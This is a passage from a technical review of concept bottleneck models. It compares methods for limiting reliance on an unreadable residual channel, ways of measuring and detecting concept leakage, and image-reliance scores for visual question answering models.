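| Classifier on CEM's embeddings | 75.0 | 68.6 |

The concept scores fall short of the full model by 7 and 15 points, and the embeddings account for nearly all of the difference. Debot and Marra use thresholded concepts. If CEM without its channel did no better than the classifier on CEM's thresholded concepts, removing the channel would change at least 7% and 29% of CEM's labels.

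The smaller gap is less certain than the larger because the same test also found gaps in a plain bottleneck, which has no channel. Those gaps were 3.6 points with labels per species and 1.0 with labels per photograph. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that they arise partly because the classifier was fitted after training, whereas the model learned its own label predictor jointly with the rest. A gap of 15 points is too large to explain this way.

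They also blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes, such as the wing. CEM's score for that concept fell by only 0.034 on average, compared with 0.017 when they blurred a random region, yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. The visual evidence was therefore affecting the predicted species mostly through routes other than the concept for that part.

These experiments don't replicate Debot and Marra's work, because they neither compute SIS nor use the penalty. Marcou and colleagues also train models with a residual, but they reward accuracy after concept corrections instead of penalising reliance. They evaluate their models by accuracy, concept prediction and interventions, so their results don't show how many labels depend on the residual.

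### Selected models and narrow tests

The plots of accuracy against SIS show only each design's efficient points. Accuracy always falls as SIS rises among such points, because the selection removes any point that would break the pattern. Evidence of a trade-off therefore has to come from how far accuracy falls, not from the downward slope alone. Plotting all the trained models would also show how reliably a given penalty weight produces a good one.

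The unpenalised models also differ from the ones other researchers use. CEM training normally includes random interventions, which replace some predicted concepts with true ones so that the model learns to use them. Marcou and colleagues replace 25% of the concepts, as in the original CEM paper, but Debot and Marra replaced only 5% for CEM and DCR. Their CEMs had less practice on corrected concepts, so they may have relied more on the channel than a standard CEM would. DCR also had a different activation function from the published version, and CMR lacked its extra training term. The claim that state-of-the-art models have low SIS would be more convincing if the models had been trained with the published settings.

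Both datasets contain small or standardised images and have few labels. Debot and Marra leave language to future work, and performance could fall further there. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs trained a small language model without its residual, and the validation loss was worse from the first tokens and stayed worse. Removing the residual is a harsher change than penalising it, because a penalty would let the model keep the residual where it helps most. The result still suggests that CelebA, where a linear model lost 0.19 points, is a poor guide to how much performance a model would lose on open text by relying less on the residual.

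Finally, no people took part in the experiments. By Debot and Marra's definition, a model is more interpretable when its labels change less often without the channel. A fairly simple study could test whether this kind of interpretability helps people. Participants would see the concepts and linear weights of two LRMs, one trained with the penalty and one without, and try to predict each model's answer on new photographs. If the penalty makes the weights more useful, participants should predict more accurately for the model that relies less on its channel.

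## Other ways to hold the channel back

The reliance penalty applies to every difference between a model's predictions with the channel and its predictions with the channel removed. Other methods switch the channel off for part of training, train the concepts first, or reward the model for responding to corrected concepts. One method has no channel and tries to recover the lost accuracy another way. Most of these methods still allow the model to rely on the channel for any given label.

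### Dropping the whole channel during training

Kalampalikis and colleagues call their model CREAM, short for Concept Reasoning Model. Its users specify which concepts may influence which classes, and the label predictor has no other connections between the two. The channel supplies one extra number for each class. During training, the researchers set the whole channel to zero with probability $p$, whereas Steerling-8B's residual dropout zeroes individual values. On average, training therefore minimises

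$$(1-p)\,L_{\text{full}} + p\,L_{\text{zero}},$$

where $L_{\text{full}}$ is the task loss with the channel and $L_{\text{zero}}$ the task loss without it. The second term improves the concept-only prediction, as described earlier, but neither term charges for a difference between the two predictions. The channel can still change any label if that makes the full prediction more accurate.

The clearest test used Fashion-MNIST, which has small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. In the incomplete version, the eight concepts are broad categories such as "tops" and "shoes". They are enough to identify trousers, dresses, coats and bags, but not to tell T-shirts, pullovers and shirts apart, or sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. A predictor that uses only these concepts has to guess on those six classes and gets a third of their images right, so its overall accuracy is at most 60%. The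 complete version adds three concepts for the season in which people wear the item. The other two tasks are the 112-concept bird task and detecting smiles in CelebA.

| | Clothing, 8 concepts | Clothing, 11 concepts | Birds | Smiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box accuracy (%) | 92.7 | 92.7 | 74.9 | 78.5 |
| Accuracy of a linear classifier given the true concepts (%) | 60.0 | 100 | 100 | 84.5 |
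| CREAM accuracy without a channel (%) | 57.1 | 92.3 | 71.1 | 80.7 |
| CREAM accuracy with a channel (%) | 92.4 | 92.4 | 72.9 | 80.9 |
| Dropout probability $p$ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Concept channel importance | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

With eight concepts, the channel raises accuracy by 35 points. Even when the dropout probability $p$ was close to 1, accuracy stayed near that of the black box. Dropout slows the channel's training, but the channel still learns to tell shirts from T-shirts, and it is always on at test time. Raising $p$ therefore can't make reliance low here. Without the channel, accuracy can hardly exceed 60%, so removing it must change about a third of the labels. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is then at most about 68%.

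Concept channel importance (CCI), in the last row, gives a more favourable picture. It starts from $v(S)$, the reduction in loss when the label predictor has only the paths in $S$, which can be the concepts $c$, the channel $z$ or both. The contribution of the concepts is the average of what they add on their own and what they add to the channel:

$$\phi_c = \tfrac12\,v(c) + \tfrac12\,\big[v(c,z) - v(z)\big].$$

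The channel's contribution, $\phi_z$, has the same form. CCI is $\phi_c/(\phi_c+\phi_z)$. Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend keeping CCI above 0.5, so that the concepts contribute more than the channel.

A model can have a high CCI and still rely heavily on the channel. Suppose it chooses among 16 equally common labels, using the concepts to narrow the choice to two and the channel to pick between them. The concepts supply three of the four bits of information, so CCI is 0.75, but half the labels change when the channel is removed. CCI is useful for describing where the information comes from, but a threshold of 0.5 is a poor guide to how many labels a reader could derive from the concepts.

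The researchers also shuffled the channel's values between images. Accuracy fell by 35 points on the clothing images with eight concepts, but by only 3 points with eleven concepts and 1 point on the bird and smile images. So these models probably rely little on the channel when the concepts are nearly sufficient.

With eight concepts, the channel's outputs for classes such as trousers were nearly constant across images, while those for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots varied a lot. Kalampalikis and colleagues conclude that the channel mainly helps with the classes that the concepts can't separate. This would be desirable, since predictions of trousers would then be almost entirely readable. But the variance is indirect evidence, because an output's effect also depends on its weight. Computing SIS for each class would test the conclusion directly.

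On the smile task, the channel's single output didn't vary, so that model didn't rely on it. The channel ends in a function that turns negative values into zero, and the output of such a function can get stuck at zero during training. Dropout was probably not the cause, since $p$ was only 0.1.

Smaller concept sets need more dropout. When the researchers removed groups of bird concepts, accuracy hardly changed until more than 55% were gone. At $p = 0.1$, CCI fell below 0.5 after they had removed about 40% of the concepts, but at $p = 0.8$ it stayed above 0.5 even with only a tenth of them left. They suggest $p = 0.8$ as a default. They also recommend first training a classifier on the true concepts, because its accuracy shows roughly how incomplete the concept set is.

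Since dropout doesn't charge for reliance, it is unsurprising that it raised SIS less than the penalty did in Debot and Marra's comparison.

### Letting the concepts learn first

If the channel fits the labels early in training, little loss is left for the concepts to reduce, which may have happened on MNIST-Addition. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by training the concept path and the channel separately.

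Their model uses CLIP, a network that represents images and text as vectors in the same space. It scores a concept such as "red" by comparing the image's vector with the vector for the word, and a linear classifier predicts the label from these scores. The channel consists of extra vectors that start at random and have no names. A second linear classifier uses their scores, and the model adds the outputs of the two classifiers. Each batch of images leads to two updates:

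1. Train the concept classifier to predict the label from the concepts alone.
2. Freeze it, then train the unnamed vectors and their classifier so that the sum of both outputs predicts the label.

The channel thus fits what the concepts leave unexplained. Shang and colleagues then replace the unnamed vectors one at a time with new vectors, which a training term pulls towards words from a large list of nouns and adjectives. One new concept, "nectar", helped separate honeybees from dragonflies. Once they have replaced every unnamed vector, the model no longer has a channel.

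Adding 15 concepts to the original 372 in this way gave 67.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 70.0% for a linear classifier on the image vectors. The method worked less well on birds, where it raised accuracy from 59.9% to 62.4%, compared with 65.1% for a plain bottleneck trained on the dataset's own concept labels and 72.1% for the linear classifier. Shang and colleagues suggest that common words can't capture the subtle differences between similar species. The concept names also need checking, because a vector close to the one for "nectar" can still carry other information that helps predict the label.

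Debot and Marra's "detach" model borrows the separate training but keeps the channel, and it raised SIS only slightly. That result doesn't apply to a finished model from Shang and colleagues, which has no channel left to remove and so would have an SIS of 100%.

Separate training alone does little for SIS, because freezing the concept classifier protects its weights but doesn't stop the channel from overriding its prediction. For example, if the concepts favour "crow" over "raven" by 1 logit, the second update can train the channel to add 5 to "raven" whenever that is the right answer.

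### Residuals that cannot affect the readable part

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, turn separate training into a general design rule called isolation. Switching the residual off after training must leave the same model as training without a residual from the start. If $\text{off}$ removes the residual from a model $f$ and $\text{train}_t$ applies $t$ training steps, the rule is

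$$\text{off}\big(\text{train}_t(f)\big) = \text{train}_t\big(\text{off}(f)\big) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

When the two paths add together, one can satisfy this by training the readable path $F(c)$ on its own loss and the residual $r(x)$ on

$$\mathcal{L}\big(\mathrm{sg}[F(c)] + r(x),\; y\big).$$

The stop-gradient operator, $\mathrm{sg}$, treats the readable path's output as a constant. The residual can depend on that output, but training the residual can't change the weights that produced it.

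If the two paths share layers, the residual's gradient must also stop before those layers, as in the precautions for the reliance penalty.

Barbiero and colleagues tested the idea on small language models with 4 to 10 million parameters, trained on simple stories with 623 concepts. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better. A plain bottleneck's perplexity was more than ten times that of an ordinary language model. Adding a residual closed most of the gap, and the isolated residual gave the lowest perplexity of the four concept-based models. Switching that residual off raised perplexity to about the plain bottleneck's level.

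The last result supports isolation, because the concept-only model seems to have lost little from training alongside a residual. It doesn't support the paper's broader conclusion that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design", because the accurate predictor and the readable one are different predictors within the same network. Turning the residual off lowers the probability the model gives to the actual next token by a factor of roughly ten (geometric mean). The accurate predictions are therefore not readable by the standard that Debot proposed with Marra, who is an author of both papers.

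### Should correcting a concept change the channel?

The second design rule in *The Standard Interpretable Model* is consistency. When a user changes the concepts from $c$ to $c'$, the logits of the full model must change by exactly as much as those of the readable path alone:

$$f(c', x) - f(c, x) = F(c') - F(c).$$

If correcting "round" lowers the readable path's logit for "apple" by 0.5, it must also lower the full model's logit by 0.5. An additive residual that reads only the input always satisfies this rule, because the correction doesn't reach it. Shang and colleagues' design is therefore consistent while it has a channel, although Barbiero and colleagues credit it only with isolation in their comparison of methods. The rule restricts the residual only when the residual also receives the concepts.

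In the language models, correcting concepts changed the next-token probabilities about a third as much with an unrestricted residual as in the plain bottleneck. With the isolated residual, which training also encouraged to be consistent, the effect was about twice as large as with the unrestricted one, and it was the same whether the isolated residual was on or off. Forcing a group of related concepts on, rather than off, more than doubled the total probability of the words associated with that group, as in the plain bottleneck.

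However, an equal change in the logits doesn't guarantee an equal change in the label. If, after a correction, the concepts favour "raven" by 2 and the residual favours "crow" by 5, the model still answers "crow". Consistency requires the model to keep the residual's contribution, even though it may come from the mistake the user has just corrected.

Marcou and colleagues take the opposite approach in their residual stochastic bottleneck, where correcting a concept updates the channel as well. For each image, the model predicts a joint normal distribution over the logits of the concepts and of the channel's units. This includes a covariance matrix, which describes how the logits vary together. If a user corrects all the concepts to the logits $z_c^{\text{new}}$, the expected channel logits become

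$$\mu_r + \Sigma_{rc}\,\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,(z_c^{\text{new}} - \mu_c),$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_r$ are the original means for the concepts and the channel. $\Sigma_{cc}$ contains the covariances among the concepts, and $\Sigma_{rc}$ those between the channel and the concepts. A certain "yes" would have an infinite logit, so the model uses a high value from its own training predictions, the 95th percentile.

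In an invented example with one concept and one channel unit, the concept's logit has a mean of −1 and a variance of 2, the unit's logit has a mean of 0, and the covariance between them is 0.5. The user marks the concept as present, which sets its logit to 3. The mean of the unit's logit then rises by $(0.5/2)\cdot 4 = 1$, which raises the unit's probability of being on from 50% to 73%. If the covariance were zero, that probability would stay at 50%.

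The model is also trained with an intervention loss. The researchers replace all the concepts with their true values, update the channel as above, and add the resulting task loss to the ordinary one. On the version of the bird dataset with 22 concepts, accuracy before any corrections was 68.2% with this loss and 64.4% without it, compared with 64.8% for a concept embedding model. After all 22 concepts were corrected, the model trained with the intervention loss exceeded 90%. A linear classifier given only the true concepts achieves 84.9%, so the channel was adding useful information to the corrected concepts.

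As a stress test, Marcou and colleagues increased the channel from 20 units to 500. Correcting concepts barely changed label accuracy in models trained without the intervention loss, but improved it about as much as it had with 20 units in models trained with the loss. Concept accuracy was similar in all the models, so the difference came from how the label predictor used the concepts.

This is good evidence for the intervention loss, but not for the normal distribution. The channel update was active in every version, including the one that hardly responded to corrections. A concept and a channel unit may rise and fall together from one photograph to the next, yet have almost no covariance for any single photograph. Marcou and colleagues acknowledge that corrections would then have little effect on the channel. Another training term may make this more likely, because it encourages the model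 to keep most pairs of variables independent given the others. With 22 concepts, the covariance matrix also grows from 903 distinct entries per image with 20 channel units to 136,503 with 500.

The intervention loss doesn't limit reliance on the channel before a correction. On the animal dataset with nine concepts, the model was 91.8% accurate, while a linear classifier given the true concepts reached 76.2%. Removing the channel would therefore probably change at least 15% of the labels.

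Whether a correction should update the channel depends on what the user wants from the correction. If the channel repeats a mistaken concept, updating it removes more of the mistake. But the correction then also changes unnamed units, so the user can no longer predict its effect from the concept's weight. Consistency keeps the effect predictable but leaves outdated evidence in the residual.

### Learning from an opaque model instead of adding a channel

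Tapli and colleagues avoid these problems by not having a channel. They first train a small network to predict concept scores from image features, then train a linear layer to predict the label from those scores. They also use distillation, training the linear layer to match the class probabilities of a teacher, an opaque classifier trained directly on the same features. Those probabilities contain more information than the correct label, such as which wrong classes an image resembles.

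| Accuracy (%) | Without distillation | With distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 (100 kinds of object) | 82.27 | 85.47 | 91.30 |
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | 33.64 | 35.44 | 47.33 |

Distillation closed 35% of the gap to the teacher on ImageNet100 and 13% on Places365. A modest gain is expected because the concept scores are already fixed when distillation starts, so the teacher can only help the last layer use the information they contain.

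Better concept scores helped more. Tapli and colleagues compared several vision-language models, which supply the scores that the concept network learns to predict. With the same image features, replacing SAIL with SigLIP raised accuracy on ImageNet100 from 85.6% to 90.1%. With a stronger image encoder as well, the bottleneck reached 96.1%, against 96.6% for the opaque classifier, so a channel could add very little accuracy.

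Like the purely linear models with random concept names, these models have an SIS of 100% whether or not their scores match the names. When the researchers used random strings as names, accuracy on ImageNet100 fell by roughly 25 points, to about 60%. Guessing would give 1%, so the scores evidently carry a lot of information about the image that is unrelated to their names. Tapli and colleagues say that distilled models need further checks for leakage.

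### Choosing a method

A bottleneck without a channel is the simplest way to get a readable prediction, if it is accurate enough and its concepts don't leak. Distillation and better concept scores are worth trying first, because neither adds an unreadable path. If the model still needs a channel, the reliance penalty is the most direct option, because it alone among these methods penalises differences caused by the channel. Dropout is a low-compute alternative when the concepts are nearly complete, but when important concepts are missing, it lets the model stay accurate while still relying on the channel.

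If users will correct concepts, the intervention loss has the best evidence, especially for a large channel. It trains the model only on cases where every concept is correct, but a user may fix only two or three. A researcher should therefore also measure accuracy after a few corrections.

Isolation is useful when an application needs a concept-only fallback, for example when a lender must be able to give reasons for a decision. The fallback is as good as a model trained without a residual, and the lender can compare its answer with the full model's. If the two agree, the concepts alone are enough to derive the decision. Otherwise, the lender can send the case to a person or use the fallback's answer. The SIS is the share of cases where the two agree, so a low score means a lot of manual review if disagreements go to a person.

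A researcher could also combine isolation with the penalty, though these papers don't test the combination. The researcher would train the readable path, freeze it, and then train the residual with a penalty for moving the prediction away from the readable one. Raising the penalty would increase SIS without making the fallback worse, because the penalty could change only the residual.

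## Checking that hidden information has not moved into the concepts

A model can reach a high Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) by moving label information from the channel into the concept values. A researcher who penalises reliance on the channel must therefore also check whether the concepts still match their names.

### How a concept can carry a label unnoticed

Suppose crows and ravens are equally common, and the concept "glossy feathers" is true in 80% of the photographs of either species. A concept predictor that can't see the gloss would minimise its loss by outputting 0.80 every time. Suppose it instead outputs 0.81 for crows and 0.79 for ravens. Both values read as "yes", and the concept's accuracy is still 80%. But a label predictor can compute the score

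$$1000\,(\hat c - 0.80),$$

which is +10 for every crow and −10 for every raven, so it identifies both species almost with certainty. A weight of 1,000 would be unusual, but if 100 concepts differ in this way, weights of 10 are enough.

The distortion raises the concept loss by only about 0.0003, and SIS is still 100%. But when a user corrects the concept to its true value, 1 or 0, the score becomes +200 for every glossy bird and −800 for every other bird, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

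A model can also hide information in which of two concepts it gives the higher probability. In an example from Havasi and colleagues, cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, but the concept predictor gives "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats and the reverse for dogs.

Leakage can also occur without such distortion. If gloss is easier to see on crows, accurate probabilities of gloss will be closer to 0 or 1 for crows than for ravens, and the label predictor can use the difference.

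### Why Havasi and colleagues added a channel

Havasi and colleagues compared hard bottlenecks with soft ones, whose label predictor receives the concept probabilities. For the soft models in the table below, they trained the concept predictor and label predictor together and varied the weight on the concept loss. A photograph counts as correct in the first column only if the model gets all 112 bird concepts right.

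| Bird photographs (%) | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, concept weight 1 | 47.7 | 75.4 |
| Soft, concept weight 0.1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Soft, concept weight 0.01 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Hard | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4 | 81.7 |

When the weight fell from 1 to 0.1, species accuracy rose by 7 points and concept accuracy stayed the same. The rise probably came from leakage, which means leakage can grow without affecting concept accuracy. At a weight of 0.01, the model almost never got all the concepts right but still identified 82% of the birds. Jointly trained soft models also became less accurate when users corrected their concepts.

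Havasi and colleagues give two reasons why hard models tend to be less accurate. One is that the concept set may be incomplete, which they address with a channel. The other is that the model predicts each concept separately, so it can't represent that an animal with fur won't have scales. The model in the last row of the table instead predicts the concepts in sequence, taking the earlier ones into account.

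When the researchers removed groups of concepts from training, a hard model with a channel was about as accurate as a leaking soft model. Without the channel's information, it did no better than a hard model that never had a channel. They conclude that the channel carries the information that the soft model leaks. The similar accuracies are consistent with this but don't prove that the information is the same.

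If a channel reduces leakage by carrying information that would otherwise be hidden in the concepts, penalising the channel could bring the leakage back. In the example with glossy feathers, sending the species through the channel adds up to $0.69\beta$ to the loss if the penalty uses KL divergence, while sending it through the concept adds $0.0003\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, using the concept adds less once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.0005, which is near the bottom of the range that Debot and Marra tried.

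This is still a hypothesis. Havasi and colleagues used the channel only with hard concepts, so they didn't measure whether it reduces leakage in soft ones. Debot and Marra assume that suitable precautions have already prevented leakage, and their main results report accuracy, SIS, weights and interventions, but no leakage score. Their thresholds and blocked gradients also remove most of the incentive for leakage. Their penalised models benefited more from corrected concepts, whereas moving label information into the concepts should have reduced that benefit. This is mild evidence against the hypothesis for their set-up, but we can infer little from it about models with soft concepts.

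### Measuring leakage

The definition of task leakage suggests a score: the information that the predicted concepts provide about the label, minus the information that the true concepts provide,

$$I(\hat C; Y) - I(C; Y).$$

In the example with glossy feathers, the true concept provides 0 bits about the species and the predicted value provides 1 bit, so the score is 1 bit. Espinosa Zarlenga also describes leakage between concepts, where the predicted value for one concept reveals more about another concept than the true value would. For example, the predicted value for "black wings" might reveal the colour of the beak. A user who corrects that value would then also change the model's evidence about the beak.

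Researchers have to estimate these quantities, usually with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the concept values. If the label has an entropy of $H(Y)$ and the probe's average log loss on new data is $L$, the concepts provide at least $H(Y) - L$ of information about the label. A weak probe may miss a difference as small as that between 0.81 and 0.79 and find no leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* addresses this by testing its measure on synthetic data, where the label depends on the true concepts and on a separate leakage term. The researchers control how much information goes into each, so they can check whether the measure rises with the leakage.

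The subtraction can also hide leakage. If mistakes in the predicted concepts remove half a bit and leakage adds half a bit, the score is zero. It is safer to give one probe the true concepts and another both the true and the predicted ones. The second probe's advantage estimates

$$I(\hat C; Y \mid C),$$

the information that the predictions add to the true concepts. Mistakes can't make this quantity negative, because the second probe still has the true values.

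### A bottleneck that restricts each concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that almost nothing in ordinary training prevents leakage. The concept loss requires each unit to predict its concept, but a unit that encoded the entire photograph would also do that. They propose penalising $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$, the information that unit $Z_j$ holds about the input $X$ beyond its concept $C_j$. $Z_j$ is the unit's value before the model converts it to a probability.

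The penalty is the squared distance between the unit's value and a target that depends only on the true concept. For yes-or-no concepts, the targets are +3 for "present" and −3 for "absent", which correspond to probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each unit.

The noise hides small differences well in one concept but less well across many. For example, probabilities of 0.81 and 0.79 correspond to values of 1.45 and 1.32. After the noise is added, the best guess of the species from one such concept is right only 52.5% of the time, but if all 112 concepts differ in the same way, the best guess from all of them is right about 75% of the time. Keeping hidden information out of the concepts therefore depends on the penalty being strong enough.

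Even a strong penalty leaves some hidden information in the concepts when they are hard to see. If a concept is present with probability $p$ given the photograph, the value with the smallest average squared distance from the targets is $3(2p - 1)$, or 1.8 when $p$ is 0.8, so the unit still indicates how visible the concept is. This is useful for expressing uncertainty, but it can also help the label predictor recognise the species.

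Almudévar and colleagues also criticise the usual way of correcting a soft concept, which is to set its unit to the 95th percentile of that unit's values for "present" and the 5th for "absent". If the unit leaks, these values convey more than whether the concept is present. In the earlier example, the 95th percentile corresponds to 0.81, the value that signals a crow, so marking a raven as glossy would make the model classify it as a crow.

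### Accurate models with the wrong concepts

Leakage through small differences in probability leaves the readings of the concepts intact. In other models, the readings themselves are wrong. *Clarity* compares models that select a few of 312 bird attributes for each photograph and predict the species from them. In some, the attribute scores come from a predictor trained on labelled attributes. In others they come from CLIP, which compares the photograph with the attribute's name. Two of the models look similar by the usual measures:

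| Birds | Trained predictor | CLIP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 77.5% | 76.4% |
| Attributes not selected | 96.6% | 95.6% |
| Yes-or-no attribute accuracy | 90.2% | 87.1% |
| Selected attributes that are really present (precision) | 53.8% | 18.2% |

The first model selects about 11 attributes per photograph, about six of which are present. The second selects about 14, two or three of which are present. Yes-or-no accuracy hides this difference because most attributes are absent from any one bird, so a model that selects very few attributes still gets most of them right.

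The paper combines species accuracy, precision and the share of unselected attributes into one number, also called Clarity, by taking their harmonic mean, so a low value on any of the three lowers the result. The first model scores 0.72 and the second 0.38. In a study, 50 participants saw the selected concepts and judged whether the model had classified the image correctly. Their average trust in each method correlated more closely with Clarity (0.97) than with precision alone (0.94). The study measures how convincing the concepts look, not whether the model used them as their names suggest.

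Wrong concepts can be simple mistakes rather than leakage, and CLIP is poor at recognising these attributes. But the CLIP-based model still picks the right species out of 200 for three quarters of the birds, so its concept scores must carry plenty of information unrelated to the concepts' names. High precision doesn't rule out leakage, because the threshold only decides which concepts the model uses, and the label predictor still receives their continuous scores. Even if every selected attribute were correct, small differences in those scores, such as 0.81 versus 0.79, could signal the species.

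### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga, who defends leakage as a way to make up for incomplete concept sets, calls it benign if it meets two conditions. Write $R$ for the part of the representation that a concept correction leaves unchanged. Sufficiency requires

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C),$$

so that $R$ supplies whatever the concepts lack. Localisation requires the information about each concept to sit in the part that a correction does change.

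The paper's strongest evidence is about how models respond to corrections. Several kinds of leaking model respond at least as well as models with little leakage. Others hardly respond at first, but do so after training with the intervention loss. In one experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 neurons in an otherwise ordinary network and trained the network with this loss, replacing the neurons' values with the true concepts. Although no training term required the neurons to predict the concepts, they learned to do so to some extent, with an average AUC of 0.81 (chance is 0.5). The proposed explanation is that it is simpler for a network to use a concept where training supplies it than to encode it again elsewhere.

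The evidence about interpretability is weaker. The bird model with 500 extra units had nearly the same concept AUC as a model without leakage (0.937 against 0.939), and similar largest weights. Without the intervention loss, only two of the five largest weights per species matched. These results show that common measures of interpretability don't favour the model without leakage. But the example with glossy feathers shows that a concept can encode the label without any change in how accurately the concept itself is predicted. Similar concept scores therefore don't show whether the label predictor uses the concepts as a person would.

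Espinosa Zarlenga accepts two safety concerns about leaked information. It may make corrections fail on unfamiliar data, and it may let the label predictor exploit coincidences in the training data. The paper treats such shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks. This is a fair account of their origin, but users of a concept-based model still face the risk.

Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove that the two conditions don't guarantee useful corrections. To illustrate the proof, suppose the label is $Y = C + 3U$, where $C$ is a known concept and $U$ a missing one, each equal to 0 or 1. The channel records only whether the predicted concept and $U$ differ. The label predictor can then work out $U$ from the predicted concept and the channel.

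Suppose $C$ is 0 and $U$ is 1, so the right answer is 3. The model predicts the concept as 1, and the channel records "same". The label predictor infers that $U$ is 1 and answers 4, which is off by 1. A user then corrects the concept to 0, but the channel still records "same", so the label predictor infers that $U$ is 0 and answers 0, which is off by 3.

Replacing the 3 with a larger number makes the harm arbitrarily large, but only if the label has no upper limit. The corrected model is still wrong in exactly the same cases, and only the size of the error grows. The intervention loss would also discourage this label predictor, because it does badly once the concept is correct. The proof is therefore a good objection to the two conditions, but a weaker one to the training method.

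The experiments test the training method. Even with the intervention loss, most correction orders passed through a point where the loss was higher than at the start. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a second term, which charges for each correction that makes the prediction worse:

$$\max\big(0,\; \text{loss after the correction} - \text{loss before it}\big).$$

With both terms, the share of such orders fell from 91.2% to 51.4%, and the average worst increase in loss fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy was about 78% in every version. The intervention loss raised the mean squared error of the concept predictions from 0.141 to 0.156, and adding the second term reduced it to 0.146. That increase qualifies Espinosa Zarlenga's finding that the intervention loss needn't reduce concept accuracy.

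The dispute matters less for the reliance penalty, because both sides should prefer to keep extra information in the channel, where it survives corrections and a researcher can measure it. If the penalty moves that information into a single concept value, a correction overwrites it, so it doesn't count as benign leakage even by Espinosa Zarlenga's definition.

### What to run before and after the penalty

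A researcher can train the same model with $\beta = 0$ and with the chosen $\beta$, using several random seeds for each, and run five checks on the same test data. The difference between the two models matters more than either result alone, because some leakage is likely to exist even without the penalty.

1. **Concept accuracy.** Compute the AUC and precision of each concept, and the share of inputs with every concept right. Overall yes-or-no accuracy is too easy to satisfy when most concepts are absent.
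2. **A leakage score.** Train one probe on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, and compare their log losses. This needs concept labels for each photograph. Labels assigned to a whole species can already identify it, which leaves the second probe nothing to add.
3. **Thresholded against soft concepts.** Remove the channel and fit two new label predictors, one on the probabilities and one on the yes-or-no values. In the concept embedding models that Saralajew and colleagues tested, the gap between such classifiers was about 13 points with labels per photograph. Some of that gap may reflect useful uncertainty about the concepts. A model that already thresholds its concepts has no such gap, but its mistakes can still carry label information, which the leakage score can detect.
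4. **Intervention curves.** Correct the concepts one at a time in many random orders, leaving the channel at its real value. Record the accuracy after each step and the share of orders in which the loss ever rises above its starting point.
5. **A shifted test set.** Repeat the other checks on data that differs from the training data in a known way, such as birds against unusual backgrounds.

No single check is decisive, but some combinations point to a particular cause:

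| Results after adding the penalty | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| SIS rises, the leakage score and the soft–thresholded gap stay the same, and corrections help more | The model takes more of its answers from the concepts as named |
| SIS, the leakage score and the gap all rise, and corrections help less | Label information has moved into the concept probabilities |
| SIS and the leakage score rise although the model thresholds its concepts, and concept precision falls | The concept predictor's mistakes now carry label information, perhaps through shared layers |
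| SIS rises and label accuracy falls, but the concept checks don't change | The concept set lacks information, or the label predictor is too simple to use it |
| Correcting every concept helps, but correcting a few often does harm | The label predictor handles partly corrected inputs badly, which can happen without leakage |
| On shifted data, concept accuracy holds but label accuracy falls sharply | The label predictor may use leaked information that no longer fits, or the concepts may relate differently to the labels |

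If concept accuracy also falls on the shifted data, the last comparison provides little evidence about leakage, because ordinary concept mistakes could explain the lower label accuracy.

The same checks could test whether penalising the channel brings leakage back. A researcher would run the sweep over $\beta$ twice, once with soft concepts that the task loss also trains, and once with thresholded concepts and blocked gradients. If the leakage score rose with $\beta$ only in the first sweep, the penalty would be causing leakage into soft concepts, and the two precautions would be enough to prevent it. If the score rose in both, label information would be reaching the concepts another way, most likely through the layers they share with the channel.

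## Rewarding reliance instead: images and surrounding text

Designers of concept-based models want predictions to stay the same without the channel, but designers of some other models want predictions to depend more on an input the model neglects. A model that answers questions about photographs may rely on the wording of the question and ignore the photograph, and a translation model may ignore the sentences before the one it is translating. Researchers measure this the same way, by running the model with and without the neglected input. Some add the difference to the training objective as a reward rather than a penalty.

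### Accuracy lost when the images are shuffled

Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, paired each question with the image from a random other question and measured how much accuracy the model lost. For a question $x^Q$ with image $x^V$ and correct answer $y$, the score for images is

$$P_V = \frac{1}{Z}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}[f(x^Q, x^V) = y] - \mathbb{1}[f(x^Q, x^V_j) = y]\Big],$$

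where $x^V_j$ is the borrowed image. The constant $Z$ makes scores comparable. It is either the model's own accuracy or the room for improvement over always giving the most common answer. On VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, the model LXMERT got 69.0% right with the true images and 36.5% with shuffled ones. Always giving the most common answer gets 31.4%, so the score is about 47% with either choice of $Z$.

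The clearest failure was on VQA-CP, a version of the data whose answer frequencies differ between training and test. For example, the training answer to questions beginning with "has" was always "no", while the usual test answer was "yes". CSS, the most accurate model on this data, answered 83.1% of yes-or-no questions correctly with the true images and 82.5% with shuffled ones. CSS trains on extra artificial examples, which had evened out the frequencies of "yes" and "no". When Gat and colleagues trained an older model with the same answers but left its images and questions unaltered, it came within 0.4 points of CSS's overall accuracy. The improvement therefore came from the answer frequencies rather than from better use of the images.

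They also concluded that newer, more accurate models tend to use images less. This holds for the three models they tested on VQA-CP, but not for VQAv2, where LXMERT was the most accurate model and also lost the most from shuffling.

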